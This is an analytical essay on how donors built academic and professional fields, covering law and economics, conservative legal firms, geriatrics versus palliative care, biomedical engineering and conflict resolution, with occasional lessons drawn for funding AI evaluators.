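The effect on regulatory cases is larger but less certain. In several versions of the analysis, judges had begun to rule against the agencies more often in the three years before they took the course, so some may have applied because their views were already changing. When Ash and colleagues allow for each judge's own trend over time, this earlier shift disappears and the jump after the course remains. But neither the regulatory result nor the one on language holds up when each case is weighted equally, rather than each judge's year of work.

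In an earlier draft, Ash and colleagues also reported that attenders favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but they dropped this from the published abstract. Their main antitrust sample had only about 100 cases, and most of the estimates were too noisy to show an effect.

The comparison also works only for the first few years, because the judges who had not yet taken the course eventually took it too. It does not show how judges who never applied would have responded. Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They reached that figure by multiplying an imprecise estimate by the share of judges who attended, so it is best read as a rough guess.

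Even with these limits, the study is rare quantitative evidence that a training programme changed official decisions, and people who run courses for AI evaluators have good reason to collect similar evidence. The study does not show whether the decisions got better. A judge who rules against the Environmental Protection Agency more often may have learned to recognise wasteful rules, or may have absorbed his hosts' politics. George Priest, a regular instructor, wrote that Manne kept the liberal economists to safe topics, such as supply and demand.

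Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded judges because it gave them a general method, taught by scholars with reputations to protect. Judges could learn from such lecturers even if they suspected a slant. This is plausible, but nobody ran a similar course in another subject for comparison. Manne's center also sent judges material and invited them to later events, so the course may have worked partly through the friendships judges made. A version of it still runs at George Mason's law school, as Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences* notes.

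### Law firms that depended on local business

The conservative law firms copied the public-interest law firms that liberal lawyers had begun to set up in the late 1960s. These were non-profit groups that represented consumers, environmentalists and other people who each had too little at stake to hire a lawyer. Foundations paid the staff, so the lawyers didn't need client fees. By 1976 there were over 90 such groups with more than 600 lawyers, and the Ford Foundation supported many of them.

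Southworth (2005) traces the response in *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*. In 1971 Lewis Powell, who would soon join the Supreme Court, sent the U.S. Chamber of Commerce a memo urging business to fight back, especially in the courts. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973. By 1978 an umbrella group had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington.

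Companies gave to these firms directly, as did a handful of conservative foundations and rich individuals. According to Rothmyer's *Citizen Scaife*, the Denver firm, Mountain States Legal Foundation, had a 1980 budget of $1 million, including $200,000 from its largest donor, the Mellon heir Richard Mellon Scaife.

Organising by region kept the firms close to local businessmen, who turned out to be unreliable allies. Teles argues that businessmen generally abandoned their declared principles when these conflicted with their profits, and Southworth likewise finds that donors' interests often determined the firms' projects. For example, a firm committed to free markets might want to challenge a state licensing rule that protects one of its backers from competition. If it has to drop such cases to keep its backers, it cannot build a consistent line of argument over many cases, as the liberal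 groups were doing.

The firms also spent most of their effort reacting to opponents. They rarely brought their own cases and usually filed amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the lawsuit. One founder told Southworth that he wanted regulators to think, "whichever way I rule, I'm going to be sued". The threat of a lawsuit could slow opponents down, but the firms had no detailed programme of their own to offer instead.

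The conservative firms' claim to serve the public was weak too. Under the tax rules, a public-interest law firm qualified as a charity only if it took up issues where the people affected had too little money at stake to justify hiring a lawyer. Large companies could hire their own. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the conservative firms "agents of corporations". One founder replied that donations from companies and individuals were a virtue, because a group that cannot sell its programme to the public probably isn't a public-interest organisation. This is a reasonable challenge to a group that depends on one foundation's grants, but it is much less convincing when the donors are companies that stand to gain from the lawsuits.

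### The Horowitz report

Michael Horowitz, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the Scaife Foundation to pay for a study of the business-backed conservative law firms. In his 1980 report, he largely agreed with the firms' opponents. He called most of the firms' staff "appallingly mediocre" and predicted that the movement would make no real mark on American law while it remained an adjunct of businesses that could afford their own lawyers.

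Horowitz wanted firms to specialise by issue instead of region, depend less on business, and move to Washington, where federal agencies made their decisions. He also wanted them to stop treating the number of amicus briefs they filed as an achievement. Above all, he wanted them to compete for the best law students, who tended to assume they had to choose between serving the public through liberal causes and selling out to a commercial firm. He spared the Pacific and Mountain States foundations much of this criticism, but not the complaint about location. One of Southworth's interviewees made the same point about location, saying that liberal environmental lawyers in Washington could have lunch with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and take calls from reporters, which a lawyer in Sacramento could not do.

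During the 1980s, conservative foundations withdrew from many of the early firms. Grant officers at Olin, Scaife and the Smith Richardson Foundation began to coordinate their giving. They backed books and research that mapped out future lawsuits, and they supported the Federalist Society, which students at Yale and Chicago had started in 1981. Olin helped the society open chapters at other law schools. Its debates gave conservative students practice defending their ideas and introduced them to people who might later hire them or recommend them for a government post.

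A second generation of firms followed, including the Center for Individual Rights in 1989 and the Institute for Justice in 1991. Both took significant cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. Teles says that none of the earlier firms came close to this record, despite millions of dollars from donors. But the early money was not entirely wasted, because Southworth found that founders of the new groups typically came from older ones.

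*The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* (Daley, 2024) gives Horowitz's report more credit for the movement's later success than Powell's much better-known memo. The report clearly influenced donors, but other, lesser-known reports reached similar conclusions, and Teles describes more trial and error than master plan. Conservatives also worked in the 1980s to get sympathetic judges appointed, so the new firms probably argued before friendlier courts and would have won more often even with the old methods. Friendlier courts cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the older firms were still operating and could have brought cases to the same judges.

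### Teles's advice to donors

Teles warns donors not to build copies of the Federalist Society, which addressed a particular weakness of conservatives at the time. He recommends spreading money across many people and projects, learning from the results and waiting decades if necessary. He also advises donors to expect to start new organisations, because the old ones changed late or not at all. He thinks the successful donors were right to trust their own judgment of the people they funded, since numerical targets would not have captured slow changes in opinion.

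He also thinks would-be imitators confuse an activity's purpose with its by-products. Professors and judges came to Manne's courses because they found them stimulating. The friendships they made there later helped with research and appointments, but a course designed mainly for networking might have attracted fewer people.

Teles's advice to trust personal judgment deserves some scepticism. Conservative foundations had presumably also trusted the founders of the first law firms, and they changed course only after Horowitz, an outsider, told them bluntly that their money was achieving little. Teles also draws his lessons from a movement that succeeded. An equally patient donor could fund a worse idea for decades without result, as cryonics shows. Patience seems safer when donors also pay for criticism as harsh as Horowitz's and act on it.

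Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, draws a different main lesson from Teles, that legal change needs a supply of trained advocates and judges as well as public demand for reform. Manne and the Federalist Society provided much of that supply. Demand was easier to find, because many of the movement's ideas suited people who already had money and influence.

The main objection to treating law and economics as a model for other fields is that wealthy backers may have mattered as much here as Muehlhauser suspects they did for neoliberalism. Manne once wrote to eleven major corporations asking for $10,000 each, and stressed what his work could mean for antitrust law. Scholars in his field thought that courts were too quick to treat large companies as harmful monopolies. Ten of the eleven corporations paid within a few weeks, and the last $10,000 arrived soon afterwards.

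Manne and the first law firms both had rich backers, but his donors had less control over the work, which more likely explains why he did better. They didn't choose which judges attended, and law schools decided whether to hire his fellows. At the firms, donors' interests often decided what the lawyers worked on. Auditors face the same danger when the company they audit pays their fees.

The objection is stronger as a warning to other fields. Causes that aren't conservative can also use two-week courses and fellowships, and many foundations could afford $4.45 million over five years. But a field whose findings are likely to cost large companies money cannot expect ten of them to send cheques within weeks. It will need donors who are willing to wait just as long with no prospect of profit.

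## Palliative care spread through hospitals, while geriatrics stayed short of doctors

The John A. Hartford Foundation had the patience that Teles recommends. From the early 1980s, it spent three decades building up geriatrics, the medical care of older people, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Yet the United States had fewer certified geriatricians in 2022 than in 2000. Palliative care, which relieves pain and distress in people with life-threatening illness, won recognition as a specialty much later than geriatrics, but by 2015 three-quarters of American hospitals with more than 50 beds reported a palliative care programme. Donors had paid to train academic leaders in both fields.

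### What Hartford paid for

John Billings, the Hartford foundation's executive director, was looking for an important problem that other funders had neglected. He told Isaacs/Jellinek's consultants that he had hoped Hartford could get things moving "without having to stay in it indefinitely" (*Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact*, 2019). The first plan had a budget of $7 million over four years, but by April 2015 the foundation had awarded almost $474 million.

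Hartford's first programme retrained 29 mid-career doctors in geriatrics, and 26 of them stayed in the field. At that rate, Hartford would never get near the 2,000 academic geriatricians that experts thought the country would need by 1990, so from 1988 it paid for Centers of Excellence at medical schools that were already strong in the subject. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Geriatric Medicine on the Map* counts 28 of these centres. They trained fellows and junior professors, who were supposed to train practising doctors in turn. By 2015 the centres had supported 1,164 people, and almost all continued to work on ageing.

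Hartford also helped pay for the Beeson awards, a competitive prize for research on ageing. Each winner received $150,000 a year for three years, according to Norman Volk, a former chair of Hartford's board, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016). In the 1990s the foundation extended its work to nurses and then social workers. It persuaded licensing bodies to put questions about older patients in their exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject.

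Training received 71% of the money, new ways of organising care 18%, and public policy 5%. Board members had met several senators years earlier without success, and the board concluded that it could do little to influence policy.

### Too few geriatricians

The number of geriatricians probably grew quickly at first. In 1977, about 715 American doctors listed geriatrics as an area of emphasis in their practice. Certification began in 1988, and by 1996 there were 11,184 certified geriatricians, though this count isn't directly comparable with the 1977 figure. The number then fell to 10,270 in 2000 and 7,413 in 2022, according to *Why physicians don't want to specialize in geriatrics* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Over those two decades, the population aged 65 and over grew by more than 60%, according to *Who Will Care for Older Adults?* (KFF Health News). Volk thought the country needed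 about 20,000 geriatric specialists.

Some of this decline is less serious than it looks. Until 1994, experienced doctors could take the geriatrics exam without doing a fellowship, so the early totals included many who had never trained full time in geriatrics. Doctors can also let a certificate lapse and go on seeing the same patients. But in *Fellowship-trained physicians who let their geriatric medicine certification lapse*, Ross, Lynn and colleagues report that even among internists who did a geriatrics fellowship, only 62.6% keep their certificate. That is the lowest rate of any internal medicine subspecialty, which suggests that the credential does little to advance a career.

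Few young doctors are replacing those who leave geriatrics. Trilliant Health's *Most Internal Medicine Residents Continue to Specialize Amid Growing Gaps* (2026) reports that the share of geriatrics fellowships that filled fell from 58.7% in 2023 to 38.9% in 2026. The fall may have been less steep, because Axios' *New doctors just aren't that interested in geriatrics* (2023) reported that fewer than half of 348 places had filled in that year's initial match. For 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *Geriatric residency slots go unfilled, report finds* gives 44.2% as both the share of places unfilled (169 of 382) and the share filled.

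By any of these counts, geriatrics is far behind other specialties. Cardiology filled all its places in 2026. The American Medical Association's *Dig into NRMP fellowship Match data for medicine, pediatrics* reports that 85.7% of fellowships starting that year filled across medicine and paediatrics. The National Resident Matching Program's *Fellowship Fill Rate and Applicant Participation Rise* (2026) reported in December that the overall rate rose in the following match.

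### A year's extra training for less pay

A geriatrician must usually train for a year longer than a general internist or a hospitalist (a doctor who treats patients only in hospital) and can expect to earn less. Jerry Gurwitz, one of the first certified geriatricians in the country, reported in 2023 that the median geriatrician earned 9% less than a general internist and 14% less than a hospitalist.

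Geriatrics stayed short of doctors mostly because of how Medicare pays. Its traditional programme pays doctors for each visit or procedure, and many private insurers follow its lead. Christopher Langston, Hartford's former programme director, told Isaacs/Jellinek, "If you can't squeeze it into an 11-minute visit, it's not happening." Suppose an 85-year-old with heart failure, diabetes and early dementia takes twelve medicines. A geriatrician may need most of an hour to find out which drugs are making her dizzy and to talk to her daughter. A colleague could see three or four simpler patients in that time and would usually earn more.

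Low fees also discouraged doctors who already had the skills. One of Isaacs/Jellinek's interviewees said that half the patients whose tests showed signs of dementia didn't know it. Their doctors had written it in the chart but had no time to deal with someone crying in the office, and more training would not have given them longer appointments.

Pay is only part of the explanation. Gurwitz also blames young doctors' attitudes to ageing, and the National Resident Matching Program told Axios that students see little geriatric care during their training. Palliative medicine, like geriatrics, takes an extra year and is not a lucrative specialty, yet it filled 97.2% of its fellowships in 2023. Since doctors will accept modest pay for some kinds of work, the low prestige of geriatrics probably matters too.

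### How palliative care got into hospitals

American palliative care grew out of hospice care, which is for people close to death. Medicare began paying for hospice in the early 1980s, but generally only for patients who had about six months to live and agreed to give up treatment aimed at a cure. This rule excluded many seriously ill people in hospitals.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, first tried to improve care for seriously ill patients by giving doctors better information. It paid for a trial called SUPPORT at five teaching hospitals, where specially trained nurses told doctors how long each patient was likely to live and what the patient wanted. The results, published in 1995, showed that patients were in just as much pain as before and spent just as long in intensive care. The failure suggested that hospitals needed people whose job was to act on this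 information.

A second donor, the financier George Soros, had started the Project on Death in America in 1994. It spent about $45 million before closing in 2003. Its best-known programme supported more than 80 faculty scholars, who were meant to teach, do research and lead change in their own institutions. The idea was much like Hartford's, and it quickly gave palliative care a group of respected academics.

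Robert Wood Johnson then paid for the Center to Advance Palliative Care, which opened in 1999 at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school. Diane Meier, a geriatrician, ran it. The center concentrated on helping hospitals start programmes. It showed doctors and nurses how to estimate patient numbers, work out staffing and present a budget to the hospital's finance director. From 2004, new teams could also visit established programmes for training and get a year of advice afterwards.

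*Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building* (Hirschhorn and Gilmore, 2004) describes several conditions that made hospitals receptive to palliative care and that foundations hadn't created. Doctors resented the rules that managed-care insurers imposed on them, the press was covering assisted suicides, and middle-aged people had seen how badly some nursing homes treated their dying parents.

### The business case

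Visit fees usually don't cover a palliative care team's salaries, so the center had to show hospitals another benefit. Medicare pays a hospital a largely fixed sum for each admission, depending on the diagnosis. If a hospital receives $20,000 for a patient and spends $30,000 on tests and two weeks in intensive care, it loses $10,000. A palliative team might spend an afternoon with the family during the first week and learn that the patient would rather go home. If he does, the hospital saves much of the cost of the second week.

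*Cost Savings Associated With US Hospital Palliative Care Consultation Programs* (Morrison, Penrod and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 2002–2004 records from eight hospitals. It matched about 4,900 patients who had seen a palliative team with patients who had not but had seemed about equally likely to be referred. Direct costs per admission were lower for the patients who had seen a palliative team, by $1,696 among those who left hospital alive and by $4,908 among those who died.

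These figures need some caution because doctors tend to call a palliative team when a patient or family is already thinking of stopping aggressive treatment, and hospital records don't capture that. Meier was also one of the study's authors, and her center needed results like these.

A later trial gives more reason to doubt the savings that Morrison and colleagues found. In *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) had 11 hospitals switch, in random order, to a system that requested a palliative consultation automatically unless the doctor cancelled it. The patients were older people with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. The share who saw a palliative team rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, but the average patient did not leave hospital any sooner. This suggests that some of the savings came from which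 patients doctors chose to refer. The trial doesn't disprove the savings, since it left out cancer patients and its main measure was length of stay.

By then most hospitals already had a palliative care programme. According to the center's staff, 24.5% of hospitals with more than 50 beds reported one in 2000, and 75% did in 2015. Among hospitals with at least 300 beds, the share was almost 90%. The center's 2019 report card, which used a different count, put the share at 67% in 2015 and 72% in 2019. All these numbers come from an organisation that promotes palliative care, and a part-time nurse and doctor can count as a programme just as a large department does. Even so, growth this large is hard to explain by generous counting.

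In 2006 the American Board of Medical Specialties recognised hospice and palliative medicine as a subspecialty. Thousands of doctors were already doing the work by then, so recognition can't have started the growth in hospitals, though it gave doctors a credential and made fellowships easier to establish. Geriatrics had received its own certificate 18 years earlier and then declined.

### How much does demand explain?

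"Hartford spent its money building the supply, but you need to create demand, too," a former member of its staff told Isaacs/Jellinek. Demand here means enough money to pay for the care, as well as patients who need it. The UCSF Health Workforce Research Center's *Geriatrician Roles and the Value of Geriatrics in an Evolving Healthcare System* finds too few geriatricians for the patients who already want them. But those patients rarely set the price, and Medicare paid too little to attract more doctors. In palliative care, hospitals expected to gain from the work and could pay salaries out of the savings.

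The best evidence for this explanation comes from within geriatrics. The academic geriatricians whom Hartford trained had the federal government as a client because it funded research on ageing, and Volk credits those grants with keeping many of them in the field. Practising geriatricians depended on Medicare's fees, and their numbers fell. Hartford supported both groups, but it spent far more on the academics and so would have expected them to do better.

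Hartford's experiments with new kinds of care fit the same pattern. Hospital at Home sent doctors, nurses and equipment to the homes of patients who would otherwise have gone into hospital. A trial with 455 patients found similar quality at almost 20% lower cost, but traditional Medicare didn't pay for it and few hospitals adopted it. In November 2020 Medicare began to pay for it as an emergency measure, and by 2024 more than 300 hospitals had permission to provide it. The pandemic explains part of this growth, because hospitals urgently needed beds.

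In Project IMPACT, a psychiatrist advised the staff who treated depressed older patients at an ordinary clinic. It did even better in its trial, more than doubling the effectiveness of the usual treatment and saving money. But it spread slowly because nobody could bill for the psychiatrist's advice. Jürgen Unützer, who designed it, worked with Medicare officials on new billing codes in 2016.

Possible savings were evidently not enough to get most hospitals to adopt another of Hartford's projects, the Acute Care for the Elderly unit. This is a ward with handrails, lower beds and staff who plan for the patient's return home from the first day. A 1995 study found that these units shortened stays and cut costs, so hospitals had much the same financial reason to open one as to hire a palliative team. Yet only about 5% of hospitals had one when Isaacs/Jellinek wrote. Palliative care was easier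 to adopt because a small team can visit patients anywhere in the building, whereas a geriatric unit needs its own ward. Palliative care also had a center whose staff spent years persuading hospitals and helping them get started.

Palliative care's narrower task may matter as much as demand. A palliative team treats a limited set of problems in a limited group of patients, and one team can make a visible difference to a hospital. Geriatricians could usefully treat a large share of everyone over 75. Isaacs/Jellinek counted just over 7,000 doctors certified in hospice and palliative medicine and just under 7,300 certified geriatricians, so the two fields had about the same number of specialists. Palliative care looks more successful partly because people count the hospitals that have a programme, while for geriatrics they count doctors and compare the total with 20,000.

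Palliative care now has staffing problems of its own. Its fellowship fill rate fell from 97.2% in 2023 to 79.5% in 2026, and infectious disease had a similar drop. Client demand helped palliative care spread, but it doesn't guarantee enough recruits, so hospitals that want a palliative doctor may struggle to hire one.

Differences between the donors explain less than they first appear to, because Hartford funded both fields. Robert Wood Johnson put more emphasis on hospitals' budgets than Hartford did, which probably mattered. But when it stopped funding the Center to Advance Palliative Care in 2006, Hartford became the main supporter. Hartford has given the center $3.3 million, compared with almost $172 million for training doctors in geriatrics. In 2015 the center began charging hospitals and other organisations for membership, and by 2017 the fees provided half of its operating budget,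 partly replacing its founding donor's money.

Palliative care could also build on hospice, which had already shown the public a better way to die, while many doctors regarded geriatrics as dull work with little chance of a cure. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but demand seems to explain why hospitals created jobs, and palliative care's narrow task explains why fairly few jobs were enough to change most large hospitals. The role of demand matters for donors who train AI evaluators before anyone has agreed to hire them.

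### Geriatric skills without geriatricians

Hartford's defenders think the foundation shouldn't be judged by the number of geriatricians. By the early 1990s it had realised that there would never be enough of them, and it began to pay for teaching other doctors, nurses and social workers to care for older people. By Isaacs/Jellinek's count, more than 90% of American bachelor's programmes in nursing now cover geriatrics. About 24,000 general surgeons certified since 2000 have had to answer exam questions about older patients. Around 40% of social work programmes added material on ageing with help from a Hartford grant.

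Some leading geriatricians want to go further in this direction. The Hospitalist reports that Mary Tinetti of Yale has told her profession to stop trying to grow. She would prefer a "small, elite workforce" that teaches other clinicians. The hosts of GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, say surgeons and oncologists have adopted geriatric principles in their training and research, which the hosts would not have expected twenty years ago. Muehlhauser judged that Hartford's strategy "basically 'worked'", and he had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without it. But he consulted only a few sources, and he found it hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

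This is a fair defence, and it would be wrong to call the programme a failure. It also suits the foundation, because required courses are much easier to count than patients who get better care. A surgeon can pass an exam question on delirium and still work in a hospital that doesn't give her time to prevent it. Isaacs/Jellinek found no agreed measure of how well the health system looks after older people. Life expectancy at 65 rose by 18% between 1980 and 2014, but it had risen by the same proportion in the thirty years before Hartford began.

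Isaacs/Jellinek's favourable verdict on the foundation should also be trusted slightly less. The John A. Hartford Foundation's grant record shows that it paid $185,000 for the review, and many of the people the reviewers consulted had received its money. They were still candid about the shortage of geriatricians, as was the foundation. In *Challenging Change Agents to Realize Promise of Improved Care*, the foundation's staff wrote that even its most successful models of care "barely begin to scratch the surface" of what the country needs. They added that geriatric experts everywhere still found records of patients who had been given unsuitable medicines and patients whose wishes had been neglected.

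At the end of 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to spend less on academic training and more on changing how hospitals and clinics work, according to its *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health*. *Assessing the Contributions of Atlantic Philanthropies' Projects to Improving Care* (Sofaer, Carby and Opatz, 2010) reports that Atlantic, another major donor to the field, had already made a similar change. Hartford gave its old programmes three to five more years of grants so that they could look for other support. Some former grantees told Isaacs/Jellinek that they feared recruitment would suffer without Hartford's fellowships. Federal money is a doubtful substitute, because two of the government's main geriatrics training programmes expired in September 2025, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *What to know about the geriatric workforce shortage*. The geriatricians'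 professional society has been lobbying Congress to renew them.

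## Biomedical engineering outlived its main donor, while conflict resolution shrank when its donor left

The Hartford foundation cut back its training grants but kept funding other work on ageing. Two other donors left their fields completely. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation ended its conflict resolution programme at the end of 2004. The Whitaker Foundation, which had funded much of biomedical engineering's growth, spent all its money and closed in June 2006.

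Biomedical engineering applies engineering to medicine and biology, for example to make artificial hearts and body scanners. Well over a hundred American university programmes now teach it. Conflict resolution, the practice of settling disputes through negotiation, mediation and diplomacy, lost a donor that had given an average of $8 million a year, and no other donor seems to have given as much since. But courts, companies and governments still use its methods, so part of the field may have moved there rather than shrunk.

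### A foundation that planned to close

Uncas Whitaker was an engineer who made his fortune from electrical connectors. When he died in 1975, he left money for a foundation and asked, but did not require, that it spend everything within 40 years, according to Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund (1975–2006)*.

Biomedical engineers then had trouble getting money from either of the two federal agencies that might have supported them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering in them and regarded them as the National Science Foundation's business. The National Science Foundation thought that engineering proposals with a lot of medicine in them should go to the NIH. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* describes this gap and adds that most universities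 also resisted mixing engineering and medicine.

The field grew slowly in these years. About 40 American universities offered degrees in it in 1975 and about 50 in 1990, according to the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering*. Peter Katona, the Whitaker Foundation's last president, wrote in the same book that the field had promised too much in the 1960s and that medical companies were not yet looking for biomedical engineers.

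In 1990 the foundation's governing committee began to discuss closing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006) gives several reasons. The committee knew what Whitaker had wanted and had seen other foundations drift from their founders' purposes. It also thought that giving away the usual 5% or so of assets a year would never be enough to establish a neglected subject. From 1991 the foundation spent much faster, giving as much as $60 million in a year during the stock market boom later that decade. By the time it closed, it had given away about $800 million, including more than $700 million for biomedical engineering.

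Much of this money went to people at the start of their careers. *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023) reports grants to 1,500 junior faculty members, 400 graduate fellowships, and 110 awards of $1 million each to help universities hire professors. The foundation also paid for new courses, internships at companies and 13 buildings.

### Making universities commit

The foundation's largest awards required universities to take on costs that would continue after it closed. Johns Hopkins and the University of California, San Diego, won the first of these Leadership Awards in 1998. Miller and colleagues report that winners had to build their new departments within schools of engineering and develop a full undergraduate curriculum. A similar $12 million award to the University of California, Davis, paid for a new undergraduate programme, laboratory equipment and hiring five professors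 within three years, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Rising Bioengineering Star Lured*.

Universities also had to put in their own money. Boston University (2001) added $18 million to a $14 million award. The University of Pennsylvania added $42.8 million to an award of the same size, as Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education* reported. These figures can overstate how much extra money an award drew in, because a university may count a building it was going to put up anyway. Still, by the time the award ran out, the university had a lot of its own money in the department and would have been embarrassed to close it.

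The undergraduate requirement probably mattered just as much. A degree programme brings in tuition fees and needs professors to teach it, whereas a research centre without students costs a university money every year. A dean who wanted to cut the department in 2007 would have had to place several hundred students elsewhere.

Philanthropy Roundtable counts 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and 80 later. The Biomedical Engineering Society counts degree programmes, which grew from about 50 in 1990 to over 100 by 2003. The number of departments grew faster partly because universities turned existing programmes, which loose groups of professors from other departments had run, into departments. A department is much harder to abandon than a programme because it usually has its own budget and appoints its own professors.

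### Who took over Whitaker's costs

In December 2000 President Bill Clinton signed a law creating the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering within the NIH, which gave biomedical engineers a federal agency dedicated to funding them. In 2006 the institute expected to award $270 million in grants, more than four times what Whitaker gave in its largest year, though some of the institute's money went to medical imaging.

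| Cost | Whitaker's part | Who paid after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Professors' salaries | Awards to help universities hire | Universities |
| Research | Grants to new faculty members | Mostly federal agencies, with some private foundations |
| Buildings and equipment | Construction grants, often matched | Universities, for upkeep and replacement |
| Teaching | Money to design courses and start programmes | Universities, partly from tuition fees |
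| Turning research into products | Internships at companies | Companies and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation |
| Research abroad by young Americans | $20 million set aside before closing | The same fund, run by the Institute of International Education for 15 years |

Whitaker's officers had prepared for this handover. In the mid-1990s they began telling other grant-makers about the field, and both Coulter and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute later made grants for it. In the second half of the decade they announced at scientific conferences that the foundation would close. Anderson reported in *Whitaker F'dn awards to end* that the last research grants, made in 2003, gave just over $10 million to 44 projects at 34 hospitals and universities. The remaining staff spent three years managing those grants and reviewing what the foundation had achieved.

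Still, one scientist said in the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* that the closure, together with tight budgets at the NIH, could have a "tremendously chilling effect" on research. The new institute's budget had just dipped slightly. Others thought Whitaker had trained more researchers than the field could employ, and Katona admitted to the Chronicle that he sometimes worried about this too. The grants for new professors were probably the hardest to replace, since federal reviewers tend to prefer applicants who already have results. People worried about slower growth and harder careers, but hardly anyone seems to have expected departments to close.

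### How much credit Whitaker deserves

Shu Chien, a professor of bioengineering in San Diego, told the Chronicle that without Whitaker the field would have taken another 20 years to get where it was. But he had led the department that won one of the first two Leadership Awards. Katona claimed less, though he had good reason to praise his own foundation. He attributed the boom mainly to progress in biology, and then to students' growing interest, and said only that Whitaker had "accelerated the process".

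Estimates of Whitaker's direct effect also vary. Duke's profile says Whitaker funded the creation of more than 75 departments, which would be nearly all in the field, while the Chronicle says it spurred the development of 30. The lower figure is easier to believe, although some universities without Whitaker funding may have started departments to keep up with those that had it.

Miller and colleagues think that Whitaker's influence probably led to the new federal institute. If so, it would be the foundation's most valuable achievement, but the evidence is mostly that one followed the other. Radiologists had their own reasons to want an institute for imaging. Whitaker was also lucky with its timing. According to *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later*, the NIH's whole budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, just as the new departments were multiplying. If Whitaker had closed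 after a decade of federal cuts, those departments might have been in much worse shape.

### Hewlett's twenty years in conflict resolution

The Hewlett Foundation began funding conflict resolution in 1984, when the field was still young. Over the next twenty years it spent $160 million on almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations. According to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*, Hewlett and several other large foundations helped build eighteen university centres, the main practitioner organisations, and the professional associations that connected them.

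The university centres, often called theory centres, were meant to give mediators better ideas about why disputes start and what ends them. Two of them, at George Mason University in Virginia and the City University of New York, helped organise a conference in 2002. John Jay College's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings* describes the plan to learn from leading practitioners and challenge scholars to produce theories that met new needs. A Hewlett programme officer became a main organiser of the discussion on international disputes, so by then the foundation was contributing staff time and ideas as well as money.

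From 1992, Hewlett also funded work on conflicts abroad and on public policy disputes, in which a mediator might help ranchers, environmentalists and officials agree on how to manage a river.

Much of the money was general operating support, which a group can spend on rent, salaries or anything else it needs. Grantees usually prefer this to project grants because they have administrative work, such as accounting, whatever the project is. Hewlett gave a high proportion of its grants in this form as a matter of principle. Losing operating support is harder than losing a project grant, because a group that could simply end a project still has to pay its rent.

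### Hewlett leaves

In October 2003 the Hewlett Foundation decided to wind down its conflict resolution programme by the end of the following year. In its 2004 annual report, the foundation said that it still valued the work but wanted to use its resources for "other pressing social issues", and that the field had matured and achieved considerable acceptance and self-sufficiency in various areas of practice. Hewlett had more than $6.3 billion at the end of 2004 and had just created a new programme on global development, so a lack of money was not the problem.

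Hewlett's spending that year casts doubt on the claim about self-sufficiency. Hewlett made $11.2 million in final conflict resolution grants, many of them for general support. It also gave grantees about $370,000 for business plans, fundraising advice and similar help, mostly in grants of under $70,000. Groups that could already support themselves would hardly have needed that help. Hewlett also began trying to interest other foundations in the field, which suggests that few were ready to take over.

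The Hewlett Foundation's records show that in October 2004 it gave the Association for Conflict Resolution, a professional body, $20,000 to study whether a national certificate for mediators was feasible. Hewlett left the field two months later, after twenty years. Fees for the certificate could have given the association a steady income, and the certificate could have helped clients tell a trained mediator from an untrained one.

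The Hewlett Foundation (2005) published its own history of the programme the following May. David Kovick, a former fellow at the foundation, wrote it within months of the last grants, when most grantees still had Hewlett's money in the bank. It could record what the programme had built, but it was too early to tell how much would last.

Later evidence about the grantees is scattered. The Meridian Institute, which brought opposing sides together over public policy, closed after 28 years, long after Hewlett's exit. The closure can't be blamed on that exit, because Meridian had received only $15,000 from the conflict resolution programme in 2003, and the Hewlett Foundation later funded its work on food and farm policy. But it shows that a group with skilled mediators and decades of experience can still depend on foundations. Meridian's leaders called the closure a "wake-up call" for foundations,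 and its announcement mentions how much unrestricted money can help a struggling organisation. Nobody seems to have tracked the budgets of Hewlett's main grantees before and after 2004, so we can't say how much the field shrank.

### Why one exit was easier to survive

A university might have hired an assistant professor in 2002 with the help of a Whitaker award. After the foundation closed in 2006, the university would still pay her salary and students would still take her classes. She could apply to the new federal institute for research money. If it turned her down, her laboratory might shrink and she might not get tenure, but the department would keep the post and could hire somebody else.

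The National Association for Community Mediation was in a weaker position. It supports local centres where trained volunteers help neighbours, families and tenants settle disputes. In January 2004 it received its last general grant from the Hewlett Foundation, $750,000 over 24 months, or $375,000 a year. Replacing that with $500 membership fees would have required 750 more centres to join, and most centres are small charities with little money to spare. No university or government agency had promised to keep its staff.

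The most important difference between these cases is that other institutions already had reasons to pay biomedical engineers. Universities wanted students, federal agencies wanted research and companies wanted products. AI evaluators that depend mainly on grants would also need someone else to pay salaries if their donors left.

Permanent posts come next in importance, but a university will promise to keep a professor only if it expects the subject to attract students and grants. The university centres that Hewlett funded seem to have been among the more durable parts of its programme, and George Mason's institute has since become a full school of the university. The associations and practitioner groups had no university to host them.

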